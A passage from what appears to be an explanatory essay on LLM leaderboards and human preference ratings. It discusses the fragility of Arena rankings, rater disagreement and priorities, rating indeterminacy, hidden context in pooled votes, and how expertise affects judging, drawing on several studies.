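| Arena, LLM judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
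| WebDev Arena (web pages) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers with web search) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| Professional tennis matches | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The basketball result shows that this fragility can occur without chatbots or careless voters. Any ranking is fragile if its top two entries are nearly equal. When Huang and colleagues took the second-placed GPT-4 version out of the Arena data, they had to remove 38 votes instead of 2 to change the leader. They suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it used expert raters and carefully designed questions, but a wider gap between its top two models could also explain the difference.

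Removing the two most damaging votes is also a worst case. When the researchers removed a random 1% of the Arena votes, about 575, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. That is far more stable than the figure of two votes suggests, but the leader changed in the other 23 trials, so the data still didn't establish which version was ahead. By comparison, a 56% share of 731 direct votes is a lead of about 88 votes, which two mis-clicks could not reverse.

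Confidence intervals only partly protect rankings from the influence of a few votes. Under a rule that Arena has used, models share a rank unless their intervals are clearly apart. Huang and colleagues found that removing 29 votes was enough to add another model to those tied for first. Arena now has far more votes in total, but it lists a new model after as few as 1,000, and a few odd votes can change a new model's score much more than an established model's.

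### When one score per model is not enough

Small leads also depend on the Bradley–Terry model being right. If A beats B by odds of two to one and B beats C by two to one, the model implies that A beats C by four to one. This rule follows from Luce's axiom, which the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Under the axiom, the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available.

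Xing shows that a ranking can put the wrong model first if some differences are easier to notice than others. Suppose that A is the best of three models and C the worst, and that each pair receives 100 votes. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, while B beats C by 88 to 12 because C's faults are obvious beside B's answers. Every majority is correct, but B has 128 wins in total and A has 120. When every pair has the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry model ranks by total wins, so it puts B first.

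Xing analysed the same Arena data as Huang and colleagues and found that no set of scores could reproduce 4.2% of the variation in results. Chance alone would produce an average of 2.5% (p = 0.008). The evidence was weaker when Xing counted ties as half-wins (p = 0.06), and mixing many kinds of questions and voters could produce the same pattern even if every voter paid attention.

A much larger test suggests that closely related models are one case where the rule fails. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, examined 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, from April 2023 to August 2024. They compared how often each model beat another directly with the win rate implied by its results against other opponents. For Llama 3 70B against the smaller Llama 3 8B, the implied rate was 60.3%, but the larger model won 64.7% of the 7,797 direct votes that weren't ties.

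The gap was largest for the most closely related models. For two versions of one model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as the scores implied, relative to unrelated models. The multiplier was 1.26 for two sizes from the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A multiplier of 1.37 raises an expected 55% to 57%, and an expected 70% to 76%. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed the same tendency less clearly.

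The economist Gerard Debreu described this kind of case in 1960, using two recordings of the same piece of music. A listener may find it hard to choose between either recording and a different piece, yet easily say which recording is better. Thurstone's full model can represent such cases because it allows the noise in two judgements to be correlated. If a rater dislikes bulleted lists and two sibling models both use them, the dislike lowers both perceived qualities equally and cancels out, so the remaining difference is easier to see. A correlation of ρ reduces the noise in the comparison from σ√2 to σ√(2(1 − ρ)). If unrelated models have no correlation, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47 between siblings.

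Votes between two versions of a model were also ties more often, at 44% compared with 35% for unrelated models. When visitors did pick a winner between two versions, they favoured the stronger one more consistently than the scores predicted. Xing's account would suggest the opposite if similar answers were simply harder to tell apart. However, Bakshi and colleagues can't rule out that the pattern comes from differences between voters or questions instead of from how people compare similar answers.

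The effect on the leaderboard is small. Most votes compare models from different families, and when the researchers corrected for family relationships, no model moved by more than 8 points and no two models from the same family changed places. The predicted odds between models from the same family are less reliable. On votes set aside for testing, Arena's ordinary scores put these log-odds about 9% too close to even.

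A company that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one should therefore have people compare the two directly. In the researchers' simulations, about 260 direct votes estimated the win rate to within 3 percentage points, while votes against other opponents left an error of about 2.5 percentage points no matter how many were collected. But an error of 3 percentage points is too large to confirm the smallest leads. After a 9% correction, a 10-point rating lead over the previous version corresponds to a win rate of about 51.6%, and confirming it would take more than 10,000 direct votes.

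## Answers that differ mainly in emphasis

Raters can also disagree about two sound answers because each is better at something different. Suppose the owner of an old house asks two AI systems for a report on replacing her gas boiler with a heat pump. Report A covers running costs, grants, noise, insulation and two alternatives. Report B covers only costs and insulation, but it has a source for every figure and a warning wherever the evidence is weak. Neither contains a mistake. Report A is better for someone who doesn't yet know what to ask, and report B for someone about to spend money based on the figures, but there is no further fact about which is better overall.

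### Errors and priorities

A rater has made an error if she would withdraw her verdict after learning more about the two answers. If she picks report B for its sources and then finds that half the links lead to unrelated pages, she will probably change her mind. A disagreement that comes from different priorities remains even when raters know more. For example, a rater may read both reports carefully, know that report A has fewer sources, and still prefer it because it is broader.

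Accuracy is the wrong measure for disagreements about priorities. The formula that turned 71.4% agreement into 83% accuracy assumes that one answer in every pair is truly better. If raters disagree only because they want different things, none of them is wrong, even when agreement is low.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the causes of disagreement in preference datasets into ten categories. They found that most disagreements came from factors such as vague requests and answer style, which challenges the common assumption that disagreement is just noise. But a disagreement about style can still involve an error, for example if one rater mistakes neat formatting for careful research.

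*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, separates systematic variation from random variation, because a model can learn only the systematic kind. This does not separate priorities from errors, because errors can be systematic too, as when a rater always mistakes length for thoroughness. To find out whether a verdict is an error, researchers have to show the rater what she may have missed and ask again.

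### A majority that depends on who votes

Suppose three people rate the heat-pump reports, and all of them give the reports the same marks out of ten:

| | Coverage | Sourcing | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Report B | 6 | 9 | 7 |

They differ only in how much weight they give each quality:

| Rater | Weights (coverage, sourcing, readability) | Report A | Report B | Choice |
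|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowner | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 7.8 | 6.8 | A |
| Landlord | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 7.5 | 7.1 | A |
| Energy adviser | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 6.6 | 8.2 | B |

If the three groups are equal in size, report A wins 67% of votes, which corresponds to a 120-point lead on Arena's scale. If energy advisers make up 60% of voters and the other two groups 20% each, report B wins 60% of votes and leads by about 70 points, even though the reports and each voter's preference are the same.

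### Whether raters see the same differences

Real raters may also disagree about the marks. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 21 LLM judges and about 50,000 pairs of answers. Each judge picked an overall winner and also compared the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail. The researchers excluded two judges that strongly favoured answers shown in one position. Pairs of the remaining judges agreed on 91.9% of attribute comparisons when they picked the same winner, and still agreed on 85.9% when they picked different winners.

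In one example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two answers about home workouts. All 19 found one answer more specific, and all 18 judges with a consistent view found the other more insightful.

Cao and colleagues then estimated how much weight each judge gave to each attribute. A judge's weights were nearly the same whichever half of the data the researchers used (reliability of 0.91 to 0.99), but the correlation between different judges' weights averaged only 0.61. LLM judges therefore seem to weight attributes consistently, but in ways that differ from one model to another.

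Seven people showed a similar pattern on 23 pairs of answers, agreeing on 62.1% of overall verdicts but 92.3% of attribute comparisons. But the researchers chose 21 of the 23 pairs because LLM judges disagreed about them, so this small test can't show how common the pattern is among people.

Agreement was also much lower on some of the most important attributes. When LLM judges picked different winners, they agreed 64.2% of the time on which answer was more factually accurate, compared with 91.5% on which was more harmful. Questions of factual accuracy often have a right answer, so in at least some of these disagreements a judge was wrong.

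### Five experts and six research systems

The Allen Institute for AI studied disagreement among human experts in March 2026, in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*. It recruited five experts through the freelancing site Upwork and paid them about $31 an hour. Four had a PhD and one had a master's degree. Four were experts in computer science and one in mathematics.

The experts judged reports on 200 computer-science questions. For each question, an expert read reports from three of six AI systems and gave them gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. This took 45 to 50 minutes. The researchers asked experts to follow their own preferences, whereas Lv and colleagues had told theirs which qualities to put first. Two experts ranked each set of reports, and the researchers converted each ranking into three pairwise verdicts.

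The two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs, counting a tie as agreement only if both called it. The researchers also report 82.9% agreement when pairs on which one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner earn half credit. That figure can't be right, because half credit on all the remaining 45% of pairs would raise agreement only to 77.5%. Full credit would produce 82.9% if 27.9% of pairs were split this way, and the experts would then have picked opposite winners on only 17.1%.

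The study mainly aimed to check ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark in which an LLM judge scores reports on coverage, relevance and two measures of how well the citations support the claims. The researchers compared the benchmark's scores with the experts' preferences using Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they have no relationship.

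| What the researchers compared | All verdicts | Only where both experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the six systems | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Order of five systems, without Elicit | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Individual reports | 0.25 | 0.36 |

The benchmark matched the experts better on whole systems than on individual reports. Much of the remaining mismatch came from Elicit, a research assistant that the benchmark ranked second and the experts ranked fifth. The researchers suspect that reformatting all the reports to look alike made Elicit's less appealing. But removing a system because two rankings disagree about it is bound to raise the correlation, so the fairer figure is 0.40, which includes Elicit.

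In longer sessions of about 90 minutes, experts also rated the reports on each of the benchmark's criteria. One expert's rankings most closely followed their own ratings for relevance and coverage, while another's most closely followed their ratings for citation support and relevance. The researchers conclude that much of the disagreement arises because experts have different ideas of what makes a good answer.

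This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. No two experts judged the same questions in these sessions, and each judged at most ten. An expert could appear to care more about citations than the others did because the reports that expert judged happened to differ most in their citations.

**Near-experts and deep experts.** Four of the experts first judged answers to benchmark questions in or near their own field, as "near-experts". All five then wrote questions on topics they had researched themselves and judged the answers as "deep experts". The benchmark's verdicts matched the near-experts' preferences on 65.0% of 60 pairs and the deep experts' on 57.3% of 75 pairs. The researchers infer that an LLM judge can substitute for a near-expert but not yet for a deep expert. But the difference of 7.7 percentage points is smaller than its standard error, which is about 8.4 points even if every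 pair is independent. The researchers also had to replace Elicit with another system for the deep experts.

A follow-up study tested for errors almost directly. The researchers showed experts 151 cases where they had disagreed with the LLM judge about whether a passage was relevant, along with the judge's reasons where available. Experts could keep their own verdict, switch to the judge's or call the difference subjective. They kept their own only about 15–17% of the time in both settings. Near-experts switched more often, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective (p = 0.004).

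Many of the near-experts' original verdicts may therefore have been errors, although some experts may have deferred to a confident explanation. The p-value also treats all 151 disagreements as independent, but they came from 20 reports and at most five people.

**The choice of systems.** Agreement rose when the researchers kept only systems that differed clearly in quality:

| Systems compared | Two experts agree | Benchmark agrees with experts |
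|---|---|---|
| Two very different in quality | 73.1% | 83.7% |
| Three very different in quality | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| Three best | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| Two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |

When one system is better in almost every respect, raters with different priorities will still choose it. Among the best systems, the benchmark agreed with the experts less than half the time. Each pair of systems was compared only about 40 times on average, so the figure for a single pair has a standard error of about 6 to 8 percentage points.

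Five experts are too few to show how common each set of priorities is. If one in five computer scientists cares most about citations, a random group of five has a 33% chance of including none of them and a 26% chance of including two or more. Asking the same five people more questions would measure their views more precisely, but it wouldn't make the group more representative.

### When several verdicts are right

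A single rater may also find more than one verdict reasonable. The landlord in the example gave the reports 7.5 and 7.1, and might be happy with either. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. They distinguish a forced choice, where the rater must give one verdict, from a response set, which contains every verdict the rater considers reasonable.

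A forced choice can hide large differences between groups of raters. In this invented example, raters who would accept either report choose at random:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only report A | 60% | 20% |
| Accept only report B | 40% | 0% |
| Accept either report | 0% | 80% |
| Vote for A when forced to choose | 60% | 60% |

Giving everyone report A would disappoint 40% of the first group and nobody in the second, even though the two groups' votes are the same. Under their model of how raters choose, Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the response sets only if there is a separate option for every possible set. A tie button could stand for "either is reasonable", but only if the instructions say so. Otherwise some raters will press it because they can't tell which answer is better.

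Forced choices can also lead researchers to select the wrong LLM judge. Suppose a person and an LLM judge would each mark a comment as both "toxic" and "not toxic" if they could select every reasonable label. When each must pick one, the person picks "not toxic" and the judge picks "toxic". A standard test counts this as a mistake by the judge, even though their response sets match. Another judge could score higher just by choosing as people do in doubtful cases.

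In an experiment on toxic comments with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by the standard test and Mistral Small ranked seventh. Mistral Small ranked first when measured against response sets, and Claude's decisions about which comments to filter out were 30% less consistent with people's. Guerdan and colleagues report in the published version that, across 11 rating tasks and nine models, the standard test selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets.

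These figures depend on an assumption about how often someone who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", because the datasets contained only forced choices. The researchers tried a range of values based on LLM judges, whose corresponding rates varied widely, from 10% to 53% on a task about fluent writing. The experiments show that forced choices can be seriously misleading, but we would need response sets from real people to know how often this happens.

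### What pooled votes measure

Preference datasets usually don't record why a rater chose an answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a vote but is missing from the data, such as the rater's income, priorities or instructions. They worked out what the Bradley–Terry model measures when it pools such votes.

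Suppose every pair of answers is equally likely to come up and the number of votes is unlimited. As with models on a leaderboard, the fitted scores make each answer's expected number of wins equal its actual number. If p(a, b) is the share of raters who prefer answer a to answer b, and s is an answer's score, then for every answer a:

Σ p(a, b) = Σ 1 / (1 + e^(s_b − s_a))

Both sums run over all the other answers b. An answer with a higher score has a larger sum on the right, so it also has a larger average share of votes on the left. The scores therefore rank answers by their average share of votes against all the others, whatever the raters' reasons. This ranking is equivalent to the one produced by a voting rule called the Borda count. A known weakness of the rule is that voters can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences.

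The Borda count does not account for how strongly each rater prefers one answer to another. In the heat-pump example, the homeowner prefers report A by 1.0 points and the landlord by 0.4, while the energy adviser prefers report B by 1.6. Report A wins two votes to one, but report B has the higher average mark, 7.37 to 7.30.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. A developer who trains the chatbot on their votes will teach it to mention the grant less. This helps the majority a little, but poorer students may miss information they need to afford college.

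Pooled votes rank answers by their average benefit if the hidden differences act like random noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every answer. Differences in emphasis are unlikely to meet this condition, because some answers divide raters much more than others. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited votes. Average benefit may not be the right goal either, since, as they point out, it could be dangerous to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences.

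Researchers tested the effect of hidden context, in this case the criterion each rater had used, on a dataset from Anthropic. Raters had picked the more helpful and honest answer for half of the pairs and the less harmful one for the other half. The researchers trained reward models on this data and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on the helpfulness judgements scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on the harmlessness judgements. The figure for the model trained on both was 25.1%, a compromise that raters had never been told to make.

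The researchers then estimated a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. When they ranked answers by the low end of that range, the figure fell to 13.4%. This method penalises answers that one set of instructions favours and the other rejects, because those answers have a wide range.

### How much tastes differ on Arena

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) used 128,317 English-language Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 to estimate how much visitors differ in what they want. An LLM judge scored each answer's factual accuracy from 0 to 10, and the researchers estimated how much each feature affected votes on average and how much that effect varied between visitors.

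By their estimates, a visitor with average tastes would choose a fully accurate answer over an otherwise identical one scored 7 for accuracy about 57% of the time. Accuracy mattered much more to some visitors than to others, and 16% gave it no weight. Tastes in presentation also varied. A visitor with average tastes would choose an answer with a table over the same answer without one 54% of the time, but 42% of visitors would prefer the answer without the table.

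The 16% figure doesn't show that these visitors were indifferent to accuracy. Some may have cared but missed the mistakes, and the LLM judge may have been wrong about others.

The researchers then simulated 1,000 users with the estimated range of tastes. They predicted how often each user would prefer a personalised choice to an answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of ten models for the average user.

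| How the answer is chosen | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| Best of ten models' answers for the average user | 54% |
| One model for each user, based on their tastes | 55% |
| Best of ten models' answers for this user | 65% |
| Best of ten Gemini 2.5 Pro answers for this user | 61% |

For 53% of the simulated users, the best single model differed from the average user's. The personalised choices behind the 65% figure came from models that averaged 63 on a benchmark index of capability, compared with 70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But much of the gain came from having ten answers to choose from, since picking among ten answers from Gemini alone reached 61%.

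No real users received personalised answers in this study, so the win rates depend on the estimated tastes being right. Fradkin and colleagues treated every vote as if it came from a different person, so they can't separate lasting differences between people from changes in one person's preferences between votes. If much of the variation is temporary, fewer than 53% of users have a lasting favourite that differs from the average user's.

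In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 Arena users who had cast at least 25 votes. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.43 with Elo ratings and only 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model. They conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most users.

However, these users had submitted an average of only about 59 different prompts each. At one vote per prompt, each model appears about six times in a user's votes, and a win rate based on six votes has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. Bradley–Terry scores are especially unstable with so little data, because a model that has won all its comparisons has no finite best-fitting score. Individual rankings would therefore look very different from the overall one even if every user had the same tastes. The correlations would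 show that tastes differ only if they were lower than those for simulated users with identical tastes and the same number of votes.

### When rankings of systems remain useful

The Allen Institute's researchers recommend preference rankings for comparing whole systems, although they found them unsuitable for judging individual reports. Random errors and passing whims tend to cancel out over many votes. Lasting differences in priorities remain, but the ranking can still show which system a particular group of voters prefers on average.

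Such a ranking is most useful when one system is better on every quality that raters care about, because changing their priorities can't reverse the order. If report A matched report B on sourcing and readability and kept its better coverage, all three raters in the example would choose A. A ranking can also be a good guide when the systems have different strengths, as long as their users have similar priorities to the raters.

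A ranking based on human preferences becomes less reliable when the leading systems have different strengths and the mix of raters changes. More votes from the same mix of raters won't help. Since May 2026, Arena has counted some votes from people who had opened an ordinary chat with one model, and their priorities may differ from those of people who came to compare two. Mixed priorities can in theory also produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, though a single set of scores accounts for most of the variation in Arena's results.

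A ranking is also a poor guide for a group with unusual needs. If most raters care more about coverage than about citations, the fourth-ranked system may be the best one for a law firm that must verify every citation.

System rankings are least helpful for judging individual answers, which is what reward models and LLM judges have to do. Fradkin and colleagues found that differences between models' averages accounted for only 9% of the variation in accuracy scores, while differences between answers from the same model accounted for the other 91%. Knowing which model ranks higher is therefore little help in telling which of two answers is more accurate.

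## Rater expertise

Suppose a man who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks two AI systems whether he can use ibuprofen for his back pain. One gives a friendly, tidy answer that he can. The other includes a warning, in the fourth paragraph of its answer, that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and may harm the kidneys when combined with some blood pressure tablets. A pharmacist would know that this warning matters. A trained grader might know no pharmacology but have instructions to give a missing safety warning more weight than pleasant wording. A careful reader would read as far as the fourth paragraph and look up the claim before choosing.

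A rater's knowledge of the field, training in the judging task and care are separate advantages. Studies that compare experts with crowd workers often vary all three at once, because the experts also get more time, better pay or clearer instructions.

### Less noise or different criteria

In terms of Thurstone's model, expertise could reduce the noise in a rater's perception, so that experts pick the same winners as everyone else but do so more consistently. It could also change which answer seems better in the first place, either because experts notice faults that others miss or because they want something different from an answer. These possibilities have different effects on the data:

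| | Experts are only less noisy | Experts notice or value different things |
|---|---|---|
| Average of many crowd votes | Matches the experts' preference | Can differ from it however many people vote |
| Ranking of models | Same order, larger gaps | Order can change |

If experts' judgements were half as noisy as the crowd's, a 20-point lead on Arena's scale would grow to about 40 points but could not become a deficit. If experts did rank the models in a different order, that wouldn't prove the crowd wrong, since experts may have different priorities.

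### The 2024 check of Arena's votes

Chiang and colleagues compared Arena votes with the verdicts of two experts, both graduate students at Berkeley. They randomly selected 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and one of two weaker models, Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The students didn't know which model had written which answer, and they checked facts with a search engine, taking three to five minutes per pair.

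Arena visitors agreed with the students on about 73–83% of battles, while the students agreed with each other on 79% and 90%. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the visitors' votes were of decent quality, and attributed the gap mostly to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

However, raters could reach high agreement here just by favouring GPT-4 Turbo most of the time. Visitors preferred it to Llama in 81.2% of battles, and the first student did so in 89.4%. If the battles in which each preferred Llama had been random, the visitors and the student would still have agreed on about 75% of battles (0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106). The last column of this table gives the same calculation for every comparison, which is approximate because it ignores ties.

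| GPT-4 Turbo against | Who is compared | Agreement | Expected from win rates alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Visitors and student 1 | 72.8% | 75% |
| Llama 2 13B | Visitors and student 2 | 77.8% | 73% |
| Llama 2 13B | The two students | 89.8% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Visitors and student 1 | 73.8% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Visitors and student 2 | 83.1% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | The two students | 79.4% | 76% |

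On average, visitors and students agreed only about 6 percentage points more often than would be expected from their general preference for GPT-4 Turbo alone. The check is therefore good evidence that visitors could tell which model was better overall, but weak evidence that they could tell when the better model had given the worse answer.

The students also favoured GPT-4 Turbo more strongly than visitors did. Their win rates of 82.5% to 89.4% correspond to leads of about 270 to 370 points, compared with 200 to 250 points for visitors. Less noise in the judgements would produce this pattern of the same winner with a larger lead. The students' main advantage was probably that they judged more carefully, since nobody had matched them to the subjects of the questions.

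These results may not apply to today's leading models, whose ratings are much closer together. In the ranking that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, the top two models were 7 points apart, which corresponds to the first winning 51% of votes, and the top fifteen were within 34 points. The versions of GPT-4 Turbo had fallen to between 264th and 284th place out of 427, and Llama 2 13B was 394th. In the 2024 data, answers averaged 269 tokens, or roughly 200 words, so a graduate student could check much of one in a few minutes, but few people could do the same for a long technical answer outside their field.

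### An hour per comparison in GDPval

OpenAI gave its graders much more time and chose them for their knowledge. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck from a client's files. Each task would take a professional seven hours on average. The main results cover 220 tasks, each with a deliverable made by a professional for comparison.

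Each grader worked in the occupation that the task came from. Graders saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained the ranking in detail. The average comparison took over an hour. Each model attempted every task three times and three people graded each attempt, so evaluating one model took 1,980 comparisons, or roughly one person's working year.

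Even with professional knowledge and an hour of attention, two graders agreed only 71% of the time. OpenAI trained an automatic grader to imitate the human graders. It agreed with them 66% of the time, and OpenAI doesn't consider it a full substitute.

Some disagreement between experts may come from different priorities. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and was especially strong on document appearance, while GPT-5 was especially strong on accuracy. Two competent accountants could choose differently between a polished workbook with a small error and a correct one that needs reformatting. The Allen Institute's results for deep experts suggest that more knowledge doesn't necessarily settle such choices.

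The grading was also not fully blind. OpenAI removed model names from the files but left the style and content unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude frequently wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that graders may have been able to tell which model produced a deliverable. Professionals who use these systems at work are probably more likely to recognise them, so recruiting experts may make blinding harder.

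### Crowds and experts on the same material

Three studies gave the same material to crowd workers and to people with more training. They asked for ratings or labels instead of pairwise comparisons, but they help separate the effects of raters' knowledge, training and care.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Three experts, a group of crowd workers and several LLMs answered 21 questions about the replies, such as how far the supporter had validated the other person's emotions. The study measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises near misses less than large differences. The median kappa was 0.58 between experts, 0.33 between the crowd and the experts' median rating, and 0.60 between Gemini 2.5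 Pro and the experts' median rating.

The crowd gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. This lowers kappa but might matter less in a pairwise comparison, because someone who rates every reply one point too high will still pick the same winner. But leniency doesn't explain all of the difference. One supporter replied that "we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive. Of four crowd workers, one agreed, while the other three thought the reply validated emotions, encouraged the person to say more or showed understanding. In 48% of the conversations that the experts rated as dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding, while no two experts disagreed in this way.

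After an hour of training, one group of crowd workers still fell short of experts at judging empathy in replies. Their kappa with the experts was 0.51 on whether a reply explored the other person's feelings, compared with 0.74 to 0.84 between experts. On whether a reply expressed warmth, however, their kappa with the experts' median was 0.70, higher than the 0.35 to 0.56 between pairs of experts. Averaging several crowd workers' ratings didn't close the overall gap, which suggests that they understood empathy differently from the experts and were not merely careless.

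It is less clear that the experts' idea was the right one. The people who had received the support also gave ratings on six questions, and the crowd's ratings matched theirs better than the experts' did, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the crowd and the recipients may both have given generous ratings out of politeness. Even so, developers should probably ask experts whether a reply follows the principles of good counselling, but they have reason to ask the recipients whether it makes them feel understood.

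**Political texts.** Clearer instructions can make a large difference even when raters' knowledge stays the same. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a passage was about taxes. The three researchers, all PhD students, and 13 LLMs labelled 100 texts per study, while 165 crowd workers each labelled 20 texts from one study.

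Crowd workers and PhD students used the same written rules, but the crowd workers consistently agreed with the students less than the students agreed with each other. They also agreed with the students less than recent LLMs did. In the seven tasks where the students agreed best, their average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61, and all but the oldest LLM had an alpha of 0.47 to 0.64 with the students. The researchers had predicted that crowd workers would do worse because they have less incentive to pay attention. But the crowd workers also had less political training, so the study can't show how much of the gap came from inattention.

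For one task, the researchers rewrote the rules with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the same three students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. They had written the new rules themselves and had seen the texts before, which probably helped. But several LLMs' agreement with the students also rose, to between 0.54 and 0.64, when the LLMs received the new rules, so the wording itself seems to have mattered.

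Knowledge of the field made less difference. Specialists labelled some of the texts from two of the studies, and Nakamura and colleagues found no systematic sign that the students disagreed more with the specialists than with one another. The check was small, and the written rules, which Arena visitors don't have, may have made up for much of the specialist knowledge the students lacked.

A claim of expertise may also be a poor guide to how well someone judges. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked 73 people to decide whether "they" in Reddit comments referred to a group, an unspecified person or one specific person. Each person judged 48 comments, which took about an hour. Hartmann's own labels were the answer key, and a colleague's labels agreed with them at a kappa of 0.83.

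| Group | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers who declared expertise in English language | 41 | 68.5% |
| Crowd workers who did not | 25 | 69.0% |
| Local students with good results in linguistics | 7 | 80.8% |

The declared expertise made no difference, but the label was poor because the recruitment site, Prolific, offered only the broad category "English language", which doesn't necessarily mean linguistics. The local students did better even though English was their second language, but with only seven of them, the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.104). Two had also taken a relevant course, on gender and sexuality in English.

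Pooling the answers helped much more than selecting people by declared expertise. The self-declared experts and local students were right about 70% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right 86.2% of the time, so many of their errors must have cancelled out. This fits the distinction between noise and criteria. Averaging worked here, where people made scattered mistakes about a defined question, but not in the empathy study, where the crowd and the experts understood the question differently.

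### Professionals in law, medicine and software

Professional knowledge could affect preferences on a leaderboard in a similar way. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied Scale Showdown, a ranking built from the votes of Scale AI's contributors. They took each person's most recent job title from a résumé, which is better evidence of expertise than a checkbox.

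In 108,176 comparisons, adding the voter's profession improved a statistical model of the votes by more than chance would explain, even after the researchers accounted for the prompt's topic (p < 0.001). In 32,535 coding comparisons, all four versions of Claude 4.5 scored higher with software engineers than with other voters.

The effect of profession across all topics seems to be small. The researchers added 209 terms to their model. Under the Akaike information criterion, a common rule for comparing models, the larger model can be expected to predict new votes better only if the fit statistic improves by more than twice that number, 418. The statistic improved by 393, or by 305 when they accounted for topic. Profession may still matter a great deal on particular kinds of question, which a single test over all votes would not show.

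Professionals also ask different questions, even about the same topic. Half of the prompts about managing large server systems came from technology professionals, compared with 30% of all technology prompts. Engineers may therefore have preferred Claude because it was better at their tasks, and other voters might also have preferred it on those tasks.

In Scale's data, legal professionals wrote only 3.7% of the legal prompts, and healthcare professionals wrote 11% of the health prompts. Gu and colleagues classified 51% of the legal professionals' legal prompts and 61% of the healthcare professionals' medical prompts as highly difficult. If Arena's visitors are similar, its rankings for law and medicine mainly show which answers people outside those professions like.

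### Arena Expert

In November 2025, Arena introduced Arena Expert, a separate ranking for expert-level questions. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* explains that a language model, DeepSeek V3, classifies each prompt by whether it shows the reasoning and knowledge of an expert in the field, without seeing the answers. About 5.5% of prompts qualified, compared with roughly a third for Arena's older category of hard prompts. The expert share may have changed since Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats in May 2026, because Arena reports that these votes come with longer and harder prompts.

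Arena doesn't check whether the person who asks a question and votes on the answers is an expert. One of its sample expert prompts is a request to explain Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and how it is used to prove that Nash equilibria exist. A professor of economics could have written this, but so could a student who has just met the theorem in a lecture. Someone can also paste in a difficult exam question without being able to recognise a correct solution. Arena Expert therefore ranks models on questions that look expert, but we don't know how many of its voters are experts.

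Model scores are further apart on expert prompts. With equal numbers of votes, the scores of the top 30 models covered 84 points on expert prompts, 66 on hard prompts and 56 on all prompts. The top model would therefore win about 62% of votes against the thirtieth on expert prompts, compared with 58% on all prompts. In Thurstone's model, this increase would occur if voters' judgements were a third less noisy. It would also occur if voters judged no better but harder questions made the real differences in quality 50% larger.

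The wider spread doesn't fully make up for the smaller number of votes. If gaps are 1.5 times as large, the number of votes needed to detect them falls by a factor of 1.5² = 2.25, but only one vote in 18 qualifies. Arena would need to collect about eight times as many votes to separate two models as well on expert prompts as it does on all prompts. At launch, the two highest-ranked models were 17 points apart, with margins of error of 26 and 17 points.

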